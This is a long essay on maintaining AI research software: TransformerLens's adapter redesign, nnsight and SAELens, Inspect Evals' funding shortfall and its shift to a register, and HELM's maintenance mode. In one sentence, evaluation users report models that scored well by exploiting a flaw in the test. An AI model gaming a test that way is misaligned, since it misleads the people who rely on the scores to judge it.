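Adding a model was slow because TransformerLens converted every supported model to fit its single implementation of a language model, called HookedTransformer. This design had served users well. As TransformerLens' *Getting Started* explains, a researcher could write an analysis once and apply it to another model by changing the model name.

Language models from different companies are broadly similar but differ in details such as how they represent the position of a word or where they normalize their activations. If a new architecture did something that HookedTransformer didn't, whoever added the model had to rewrite that part in TransformerLens, convert the model's weights, and check that the copy gave the same outputs as the original on Hugging Face, the platform where most developers publish open models. If the outputs differed, researchers could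 be studying a slightly different model from the one they thought they had loaded.

Meyer listed three possible solutions in 2024. The library could wrap the Hugging Face version of a model, let other people publish plug-ins for new models, or break the configuration into parts that different models could share. He thought it very likely that none of them would be the answer.

TransformerLens 3.0, which Larson released on 17 April 2026 after more than a year of work, has a new component called TransformerBridge. It runs the original Hugging Face code and attaches hooks, which are points where a researcher can read or change activations. For each architecture, a contributor writes an adapter that identifies which parts of the code handle attention, normalization, and so on. The TransformerLens guide describes this work as "mostly bookkeeping". One adapter covers a whole family of models, including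 different sizes and fine-tuned versions.

Meyer's second idea is also still in use. TransformerLens' *External Architecture Adapter Registration* explains that anyone can now publish an adapter in a separate package, which TransformerLens will find once the user has installed it. A research group that needs support for an obscure model no longer has to wait for Larson to review its code.

### Whether adapters save work

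TransformerLens supported roughly two dozen model families when Meyer released version 2.0 in 2024. Version 3.0 began with 48 architectures, and by early September 2026 the project listed more than 140 families. Even if the project counted families and architectures somewhat differently, it has added support for new models far faster since version 3.0 than before.

Some of the credit belongs to AI coding tools, which improved at the same time as the redesign. In April, Larson was already building a tool to have Anthropic's Claude draft adapters. Claude Fable 5 is listed as co-author of dozens of changes in the project's log for a large batch of adapters completed over the summer. AI might also have sped up reimplementing models the old way, but writing adapters suits it better because a program can automatically compare the result with the original model.

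Nobody has published how many hours it took to add a model before the redesign, or how many it takes now. Suppose the redesign took 1,000 hours and each adapter saves 20. The project would recover that time after 50 architectures, and it added more than 90 in under five months. The hour figures are invented, and the result also depends on whether researchers want the extra models, since an adapter that nobody uses saves no time and adds code to maintain.

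In July 2026, the project updated its list of unsupported architectures, removing 49 that had gained an adapter or turned out to be supported already and adding 19 new ones. The total fell by only about 6%, from 514 to 484. Most of the remaining architectures are probably too obscure to generate many requests, but new ones will keep arriving as long as companies release models.

Checking the adapters is harder to automate. By July, the project had verified 1,109 of the 15,585 models it listed as supported, or 7%. That low figure is less alarming because models in a family share an adapter. Some large models don't fit on the developers' hardware, so the developers tested those adapters on tiny versions with random weights. One such test missed a serious fault. When the developers ran the real Trinity-Nano, which has 6 billion parameters, in the mode that imitates the old library, its prediction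 error (the loss) was 10.87 instead of 2.34. Three of the project's four main checks had passed.

Another bug affected models that use dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. TransformerBridge left dropout on after training, so the same prompt could give different results. The developers found this while adding a model from ByteDance and fixed it for every model. Either bug could occur without crashing a user's program.

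### Migration and compatibility

Users also have to adapt their own code. The old library simplified a model's weights as it loaded them, for instance by merging a normalization step's scaling factors into the next layer. This changes the model's activations but not its predictions. Version 3.0 keeps the original weights unless the user turns on a compatibility mode. Someone who changes only the line that loads the model in an old analysis may therefore get different activations without an error message, and then open an issue to ask why.

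According to TransformerLens's migration guide, version 3.0 also dropped four loading options, including the one for spreading a model over several graphics processors, and anyone who relied on them should file an issue. Larson promised to treat anything that worked in version 2 and fails in version 3 as a bug. The promise is fair to users, but it commits him to more support at the busiest time.

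The old names for hooks still work because the library translates them into the new ones. Larson warns that these aliases have "a real maintenance cost" and may be removed in version 4. HookedTransformer is also due for removal then, so some users face a second migration.

Until that happens, the project has to maintain two systems. In June 2026, TransformerLens' *Contributing* warned that the main tests of HookedTransformer as a whole were disabled because of a fault in the testing system, so changes to its internals were going in "essentially untested" at that level. People with older projects are the most likely to depend on this code, and they might not read the contributors' guide.

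Some of the work has moved to Hugging Face's Transformers library, whose maintainers now write or review the code that the adapters wrap. In March 2026, Hugging Face's *Contribute to 🤗 Transformers* described the project as overwhelmed by pull requests and comments from AI coding agents, and by June the maintainers were apologizing in advance for slow reviews. Raskin and colleagues also found more pull requests labelled as slop there than in any other project. If reviews of new models slow down at Transformers, TransformerLens users may have to wait longer for those models, and Larson can do little about it.

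Changes to Transformers can also break adapters. The TransformerLens developers had to adjust their code for version 5 of Transformers and later correct layer names for an update to that version. But repairing some adapters after an update still takes less work than reimplementing every new model, and the developers have reduced the amount of code that needs repair. For example, they merged the shared parts of six related adapters, which cut 948 lines to 282.

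The redesign seems worthwhile for a project whose main problem was a stream of similar requests. It is less helpful to a maintainer who spends most of the day on bugs and questions, because a library that supports more models will probably attract more users who report bugs and ask questions.

### SAELens and nnsight

SAELens is a library for training and studying sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature has a recognizable meaning. Just before releasing TransformerLens 2.0, Meyer removed its new support for sparse autoencoders and sent users to SAELens. Handing this work to specialists was sensible, given that Ingress NGINX's maintainers had accepted additions one by one and then had to keep supporting them.

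In December 2025, the README of *SAELens* (Bloom, Tigges and colleagues, 2024) listed Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin as its four maintainers. It is unclear who pays them. Duong's route is encouraging. He started as a beginner, and a project that turned beginners away would have lost him. *Fixing open issues in TransformerLens* (Duong, 2024) describes that work as his first contribution to open source, and he was the second most active author in the sample of 102 pull requests.

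SAELens also had a disruptive redesign in version 6, which restructured the training code and came with a migration guide. A researcher who uses both libraries may have had to update the same project twice.

The third library, nnsight, comes from NDIF, a team at Northeastern University. It also lets researchers read and change activations, but NDIF advertises that nnsight runs on any model written in PyTorch, the standard Python toolkit for neural networks. Researchers can also use it to study large models on NDIF's servers. The university presumably pays at least some of the team, though this doesn't mean anyone is paid specifically to answer issues.

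| Tool | Maintained by | Issues and pull requests | Reply time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Larson and Meyer (June 2026) | 4 new issues and 36 new pull requests in 30 days (12 April 2026) | About a week |
| SAELens | Four named people (December 2025) | No figures found | No figure found |
| nnsight | NDIF team | 42 open issues and 14 open pull requests (20 January 2026); 12 new issues and 7 new pull requests in 30 days (26 February 2026) | About a day |

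The monthly figures and reply times come from *TransformerLens by TransformerLensOrg* and *nnsight by ndif-team*, two pages on SourcePulse, a site that gathers statistics about GitHub projects. The reply times are rough, and a quick first reply doesn't mean the problem was fixed quickly. The monthly figures also cover different 30-day periods. TransformerLens's period ended five days before a major release, and Larson may have opened many of the 36 pull requests himself.

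Adapters probably won't eliminate support work. Users of nnsight opened three times as many issues in a month as users of TransformerLens, although nnsight had only about a third as many stars and didn't need to reimplement each model. Some of those issues may have concerned the connection to NDIF's servers, which TransformerLens doesn't have.

The backlog at nnsight has grown along with its popularity. In October 2024, Ecosyste.ms listed 388 stars and 29 open issues, a count that on GitHub normally includes pull requests. Both numbers had roughly doubled by 20 January 2026, when NDIF's GitHub page showed 777 stars and 56 open issues and pull requests. If the team were losing control, the backlog would grow much faster than the user base, so the team seems to be keeping up with new demand without reducing the backlog. The same team had a dozen public repositories in January and 15 in April.

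The maintainers of SAELens and nnsight don't seem to have complained publicly about the workload. That isn't strong evidence that they are content, because people wouldn't usually mention being tired in a README or a release announcement, and nobody has surveyed them.

### Tools that stopped

Some interpretability tools have no visible maintainer. The tuned-lens package shows how a model's prediction develops from layer to layer. Its developers published eight versions between March and July 2023 and, according to Ecosyste.ms, had released nothing further by September 2025. As often happens with research software, they may have finished their paper and moved on, and the package may still do what they wanted. But PyTorch and Transformers have changed a great deal since 2023, so anyone repeating the original analysis may have to install old versions of both.

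OpenAI's transformer-debugger had more obvious unmet demand. In November 2024, Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / openai/transformer-debugger issues and pull requests* showed a user's error report that had been open for four months. By April 2026, the tool had around 4,000 stars, compared with TransformerLens's 2,600, but nobody had updated it for about a year. OpenAI could easily have afforded a maintainer, so lack of money can't explain this. The company presumably had other priorities, like many of the individuals who told Tidelift why they had quit or considered quitting a project.

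## Inspect Evals and other evaluation libraries

Teams that maintain safety research tools rarely publish how many hours they have for the work. The maintainers of Inspect Evals did in autumn 2025, when they asked for funding and compared the engineering time they expected to have with the time they thought they needed. They have since limited what outsiders can submit. They have said publicly that they have more work than time, but they have not described burnout.

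### The framework and the collection

Inspect and Inspect Evals are easy to confuse. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Meridian Labs develop Inspect, a framework for writing and running tests of AI models. According to its documentation, each evaluation has a dataset of questions or tasks, a solver that gets an answer from the model, and a scorer that marks the answer. The solver may send the model a single question or let it work as an agent, for example by running commands in a sealed-off computer until it finds a hidden password.

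Inspect Evals is a collection of ready-made evaluations that run on Inspect. A researcher who wants to measure a model's hacking ability can run Cybench, a set of security challenges, with one command instead of repairing the original researchers' code. UK AISI announced the collection on 13 November 2024. It had built the collection with the Vector Institute and Arcadia Impact, a London organization, and was looking for more evaluations, as Allaire wrote in *Announcing Inspect Evals*. A separate team runs the collection. Jay Bailey, its technical lead, explained this on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he called the structure "pretty confusing".

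The users include UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, which both test models before release, as well as METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and the research organization RAND. Government testers may base a verdict on these evaluations, but they also run them to check that they have set up a new model correctly or to make sense of a strange result from another test. A broken evaluation would cause trouble even in these checks, because the testers might blame the model or their own equipment.

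### The work behind each evaluation

Researchers often publish a benchmark with code that worked well enough for their paper. Before the benchmark can be added to Inspect Evals, someone has to rewrite the code for Inspect and check that it still gives similar results. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the first eight months of this work, during which the collection grew to more than 70 evaluations.

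Contributors run a leading model on the new version and compare its score with the published one. If the two differ by more than 5%, they have to find out why. Gaps this large are fairly common because the original researchers leave out details such as the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. Contributors also save money by testing a random 10–20% of the questions or spending no more than $100, so some of the differences are due to chance. If a model would score 70% on the whole benchmark and a contributor tests it on 100 random questions, the score will be off by more than five percentage points about a quarter of the time, and someone will have to look for a bug even when the new version is correct.

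Agent evaluations are harder to check. They often have few tasks, and a model may fail all of them, so contributors read the logs to see whether the model couldn't do the tasks or a tool was broken. Whenever an evaluation changes, people have to repeat the manual tests.

To get more of this done, the team organized volunteers into five-week groups of one manager and five to ten engineers. The volunteers wrote a plan, which the manager and another volunteer reviewed, and then tested each other's code in pairs. Abbas and colleagues concluded that these groups had increased contributions without lowering quality. But the volunteers' job was to add evaluations, and the collection needed maintenance long after the five weeks ended.

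Some of that later work is routine. The September 2026 release, UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), did not support Python 3.14. Two months later, all but one of the evaluations in UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) were supposed to run on it. Over the same period, the minimum version of Inspect that the collection required rose from 0.3.261 to 0.3.285. Few users will have noticed these changes, as is usual when maintenance goes well.

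### The appeal for money

Arcadia Impact had managed Inspect Evals under contract to UK AISI since January 2025. By September, the collection had more than 90 evaluations, and users were sending more issues and pull requests. Arcadia asked AISI to raise its capacity from 1.5 full-time-equivalent staff to 3.0, but got 1.2. Arcadia attributed the cut to AISI's budget and to a new requirement to pay 20% value-added tax out of the contract. It then asked for $50,000 on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, to cover September to November.

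The team had set itself targets after users and contributors complained about slow responses. It aimed to give a first reply to a pull request within three days and later replies within 24 hours, and to respond to bug reports within three days, usually with a fix. It calculated from unpublished past data that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to meet these targets more than 80% of the time, but it expected to have fewer than 45.

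Arcadia did not state whether these hours were per week or per month. They were probably per week, because 1.2 FTE comes to 45 hours if a full-time week is 37.5 hours. The 68 hours also left out any growth in demand and occasional urgent requests from what Arcadia called "high-profile users", who needed an answer within about 24 hours. The team tried to keep some time free for these requests. Spare hours are hard to justify in a budget, but without them a single urgent request delays work for everyone else.

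The team needed 68 hours to respond promptly. It could have kept the backlog from growing with fewer, but how many fewer depends on how long each item took. If the hours are weekly and the simple queue model applies, an average of two hours per item would mean about 60 hours of incoming work a week, and with 45 hours the backlog would grow by nearly eight items a week. At an average of eight hours per item, only about 38 hours of work would come in, so the team could keep up with 45 hours but would finish only about a third of items within three days. These figures are rough, partly because the target for a pull request was a first reply, while the model measures finished work. But they show that a shortage of 23 hours could mean anything from slow replies to a backlog that keeps growing.

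People asking for money also have a reason to stress how badly they need it. Arcadia warned that if it had to cut its engineers' hours, most reviews and bug fixes "would essentially come to a halt". That sounds worse than the effect of having 45 hours instead of 68. Its staffing figures are also hard to reconcile. It had £53,000 for 1.2 FTE, and it said an extra $50,000 would bring the total to £90,000 and pay for about 3.0 FTE. The extra money, about £37,000, would therefore pay for about 1.8 FTE, more than the first £53,000 did. The two FTE figures may not count the same people or costs.

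The appeal included statements from satisfied users. One contributor called the reviews "incredibly fast" and said they usually came within 24 hours. Anthony Duong, who also helps maintain SAELens, reported that the team had reviewed five of his six pull requests within three business days. That is 83%, just above the target, but six is a tiny sample, and three business days can be longer than three ordinary days. A researcher at UK AISI wrote that the maintainers were "always responsive".

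This praise is consistent with the complaints about slow replies. The team may have become faster after setting its targets, and people who had waited weeks for a review were less likely to write a statement supporting the request. All the statements describe how the team worked before the cut. They suggest that the maintainers were keeping up fairly well then, at least with some contributors, but they can't show whether 45 hours would have been enough.

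The donors gave the full amount. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, gave $10,000 and wrote that a large funder should provide "hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars". Neel Nanda, who wrote TransformerLens, gave the last $20,000. He noted that evaluations weren't his field, but he gave because of the endorsements and the organizations using the collection. He agreed that a larger funder should eventually take over.

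With the money, six people planned to work 109 to 133 hours a week between them. Without the manager, the total was 89 to 113 hours, well above the 68 the team wanted. But 40 of those hours were Bailey's, who wasn't due to start until mid-October and whose job included improving the evaluations. The other four engineers had 49 to 73 hours between them. One worked at a bank, one was studying for a degree and one was also contracting for Anthropic. A busy month for any of those three could have taken the team below its target again.

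It is odd that individual donors had to provide the money. UK AISI depended on the collection, and five of its staff wrote in support of the appeal, yet it had paid for less than half of the capacity that the maintainers requested. The staff who ran the evaluations presumably didn't control the budget. The primary maintainer of an ordinary library could have told a demanding user to wait, but Arcadia's most demanding users may have worked for the institute that decided whether to renew its contract.

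### From a collection to a register

In May 2026, the Inspect Evals team stopped adding evaluations to its collection. *About the Register* explains that the collection by then contained more than 120 evaluations, and that keeping them compatible and up to standard in a single package "was not sustainable". Since 8 May, contributors have had to keep the code for new evaluations in their own repositories. The team lists these evaluations in a register, which appears in the same documentation as the older ones.

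The first reason was that evaluations interfere with one another. If one works only with version 2 of a library and another only with version 3, a single package can't easily support both. Maintainers who fix the versions to keep results reproducible create these conflicts, but if they don't fix them, a library update can change the scores. Arcadia had already described in its appeal how version 4.0.0 of a Hugging Face library stopped some evaluations from working.

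The second reason was the effort of checking everything. Users wanted reliable evaluations, but contributors had to go through a long review to get one accepted. In September 2025, even 68 hours a week would have given the team only about 45 minutes per evaluation, or 34 minutes with 120 evaluations. These averages are too simple, since many evaluations need no attention in most weeks, but they help explain why a policy of accepting every good contribution couldn't last.

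The team did not cite tired maintainers as a reason. Helm, a tool for installing software on Kubernetes, had earlier outgrown its single shared collection and moved to a register too.

Outsiders could still fix bugs for a while after the change in May. In the *Technical Contribution Guide* for Inspect Evals, revised after that change, the team welcomes fixes to existing evaluations and promises to review them within a couple of days, after a first check by a language model. However, the package page for the release of 25 September 2026 states that the project now accepts pull requests only from contributors it has approved in advance. The rule was still there on 23 November. The notice gives neither a date nor a reason for the rule, but it probably began between May and late September.

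AI-generated contributions are one possible explanation, since maintainers elsewhere have restricted pull requests because of them. The contribution guide offers some support for this, because in it the maintainers ask people to test AI-written code before submitting it and to write their own replies to human reviewers. They "do not wish to converse with an AI" that hasn't been labelled as one. But they also recommend coding agents in the guide, so they don't object to AI as such. They may have wanted fewer reviews. After the xz Utils backdoor, they may also have worried about strangers changing code that governments run. Any of these could explain the rule, and no public evidence shows which one does.

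A user who finds a bug can still open an issue, and the team asks for a log that shows the problem, which should save the maintainers some of the work of reproducing it. But a user who has already written a fix can't submit it without prior approval, so someone on the team may have to write it again.

The rule also makes it harder for newcomers to prove themselves. Matt Fisher joined as a volunteer in July 2024, and six months later he was the project's main senior engineer. A volunteer like him would now have to get approval first, or become known by building an evaluation elsewhere.

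### Who does the maintenance now

Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains Inspect Evals. Bailey mentioned a restructuring while Arcadia still ran the project, but it isn't clear how many of Arcadia's engineers moved to Generality Labs. The maintainers still have more than 120 older evaluations to look after, and the register mainly keeps that number from growing.

For newer evaluations, the authors do the work. According to the Inspect Evals guide to the register, they should use Inspect, declare the other software their code needs, and name the exact version of the code that users should run. A program then checks that the repository exists and that nobody has already registered the same evaluation. For new entries and significant changes, Anthropic's Claude checks that the description matches the code and looks for dangers such as hidden cryptocurrency mining, though a maintainer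 can overrule its objections. The human reviewer has much less to do than before, because most quality problems no longer prevent an evaluation from being listed.

Naming an exact version keeps results stable and prevents an author from secretly adding harmful code later. But if the author fixes a scoring error, users who follow the instructions will keep running the faulty version until someone updates the register.

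Some authors will lose interest before then. Many will probably move on, as Astropy's former contributors did, and nobody has promised to take over from them. Arcadia argued in its appeal that, without Inspect Evals, people would have to rely on "unmaintained research code from individual repos". Under the register, people again have to use code from individual repositories, although it now at least follows a common format.

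Users have more to check as well. According to Arcadia's account of the feedback it received from UK AISI and CAISI in September 2025, some users didn't trust evaluations and already had to test them themselves. They had found evaluations that crashed, tools with the wrong settings, and models that got good scores by exploiting a flaw in the test. An institute with its own engineers can check for such faults, but a student may copy the score into a paper without checking it.

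This is a reasonable way to protect a small team, and it may let more people share their evaluations. But some of the maintenance moves to people who are less likely to be paid for it, and some probably won't get done.

### HELM and the LM Evaluation Harness

HELM, a collection of evaluations and leaderboards from Stanford University, has cut back further. Its *Maintenance Mode Policy* took effect on 1 June 2026, less than a month after Inspect Evals stopped taking new code. Volunteers now maintain HELM when they have time. They won't add features or put new evaluations on the leaderboards, and they warn that parts of HELM may stop working as AI companies withdraw old models or change their APIs.

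HELM still accepts some contributions, including fixes for significant bugs and support for well-known models. Contributors have to open an issue and wait for a maintainer to agree before they send code, and the maintainers close pull requests that have no issue attached. The maintainers have also stopped supporting research collaborations "due to the lack of bandwidth", but they don't say why HELM went into maintenance mode, and they publish no figures on staff or backlog. The grant may have ended, the students may have graduated, or the researchers may have moved on to work that interested them more.

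The maintainers are still stepping back in a better way than many do, because users know what help to expect and have been given suggestions for other tools. Users who switch will report bugs to their new tool's maintainers instead, so even a well-handled retirement at one project can add to the work at another.

The LM Evaluation Harness, from the open research group EleutherAI, is a likely destination for contributors who run into the limits at Inspect Evals or HELM. Its contributor guide still begins with a welcome. Newcomers have to sign a licence agreement, and the guide explains how to run the tests, but it sets no comparable limits. It also doesn't mention staffing, so the welcome isn't evidence that the maintainers have time to spare.

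| | Inspect Evals | HELM | LM Evaluation Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers | Generality Labs, a non-profit | Volunteers | No staffing figures found |
| New evaluations | Listed in a register, with the code kept elsewhere | Notable ones only, and none on the leaderboards | Accepted |
| Fixes from outsiders | Only from approved contributors | Significant bugs, after a maintainer agrees | Accepted |
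| Backlog | No recent figures found | No figures found | No figures found |
| Reason for limits | Quality and compatibility for the first, none given for the second | None given for maintenance mode | No comparable limits found |

The two projects cut back within a month of each other, which could suggest a wider problem with evaluation libraries. It could also be a coincidence, since their stated reasons differ and HELM's maintainers gave hardly any. Both projects face work that keeps growing for as long as researchers publish benchmarks and companies replace their models.

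### Where dependence concentrates

Apollo Research gave up its own evaluation framework for Inspect after a three-month trial. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that organizations were separately solving the same problems, such as how to run an agent safely, and had trouble sharing evaluations written for different frameworks. Apollo also expected Inspect to gain features that would have taken Apollo months to build.

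Apollo had been sceptical at first. Converting its existing evaluations might take weeks, and it would lose control over major design decisions and have to wait for somebody else's maintainers to add the features it needed. The Inspect team overcame these doubts largely by responding quickly. Apollo often got good answers to complicated questions within minutes or hours, and some features arrived the morning after it asked for them. It also trusted the team to maintain Inspect "for at least a few years".

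Each new user who gets this treatment makes it harder to provide. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* quotes a METR engineer who calls Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations, and METR has built its own testing platform on top of it. Other government institutions have also adopted the framework. Together, these organizations probably spend less on software than if each had built its own. But a serious fault in Inspect could interrupt work at all of them, whereas a fault in Apollo's old framework would have disrupted only Apollo.

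Shared code can also hide mistakes. Abbas and colleagues warn that central collections could become "single points of failure" and spread errors through the field. If two institutes write their own versions of a test and one contains a scoring error, their results will disagree and somebody will probably investigate, but if both run the same code, they will get the same wrong number. CAISI based its version of Cybench on the one in Inspect Evals, so agreement between the British and American institutes' Cybench results is weaker evidence than it seems.

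Inspect itself has attracted more than 240 contributors, but a few people have done most of the work. A copy of Ecosyste.ms' figures, apparently from late August 2025, lists the 15 accounts that had opened the most pull requests, 1,316 in all. JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, had opened 655 of these, about half, from two accounts, and one other account had opened 345. These aren't exact shares of the work, because pull requests vary greatly in size and the list leaves out everyone below the top 15. Still, if Allaire had stopped that summer, the other contributors would have had a lot to take over.

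Maintainers often stop working on a project when they change jobs, but Allaire continued. He worked at UK AISI when he announced Inspect Evals and later founded Meridian Labs, which now develops Inspect with the institute. Inspect's *Changelog* shows that the team was still adding features on 31 October 2026, so Apollo's bet has proved right so far.

Some of the other work on Inspect has been much less securely funded. In *1 month full time contributing software to inspect*, Duong reports 56 merged pull requests across the Inspect projects, including 28 in the framework and 25 in Inspect Evals. He planned to spend two months on this work but stayed for seven. Hobbhahn twice gave him $10,000, but Duong thought he would need $15,000 a month to replace a salary in industry. He worked unpaid for the last five months while he looked for longer-term funding. He didn't sound burned out, and wrote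 that he "really" wanted to continue. By then, Meridian Labs had based parts of two of its own packages on his code.
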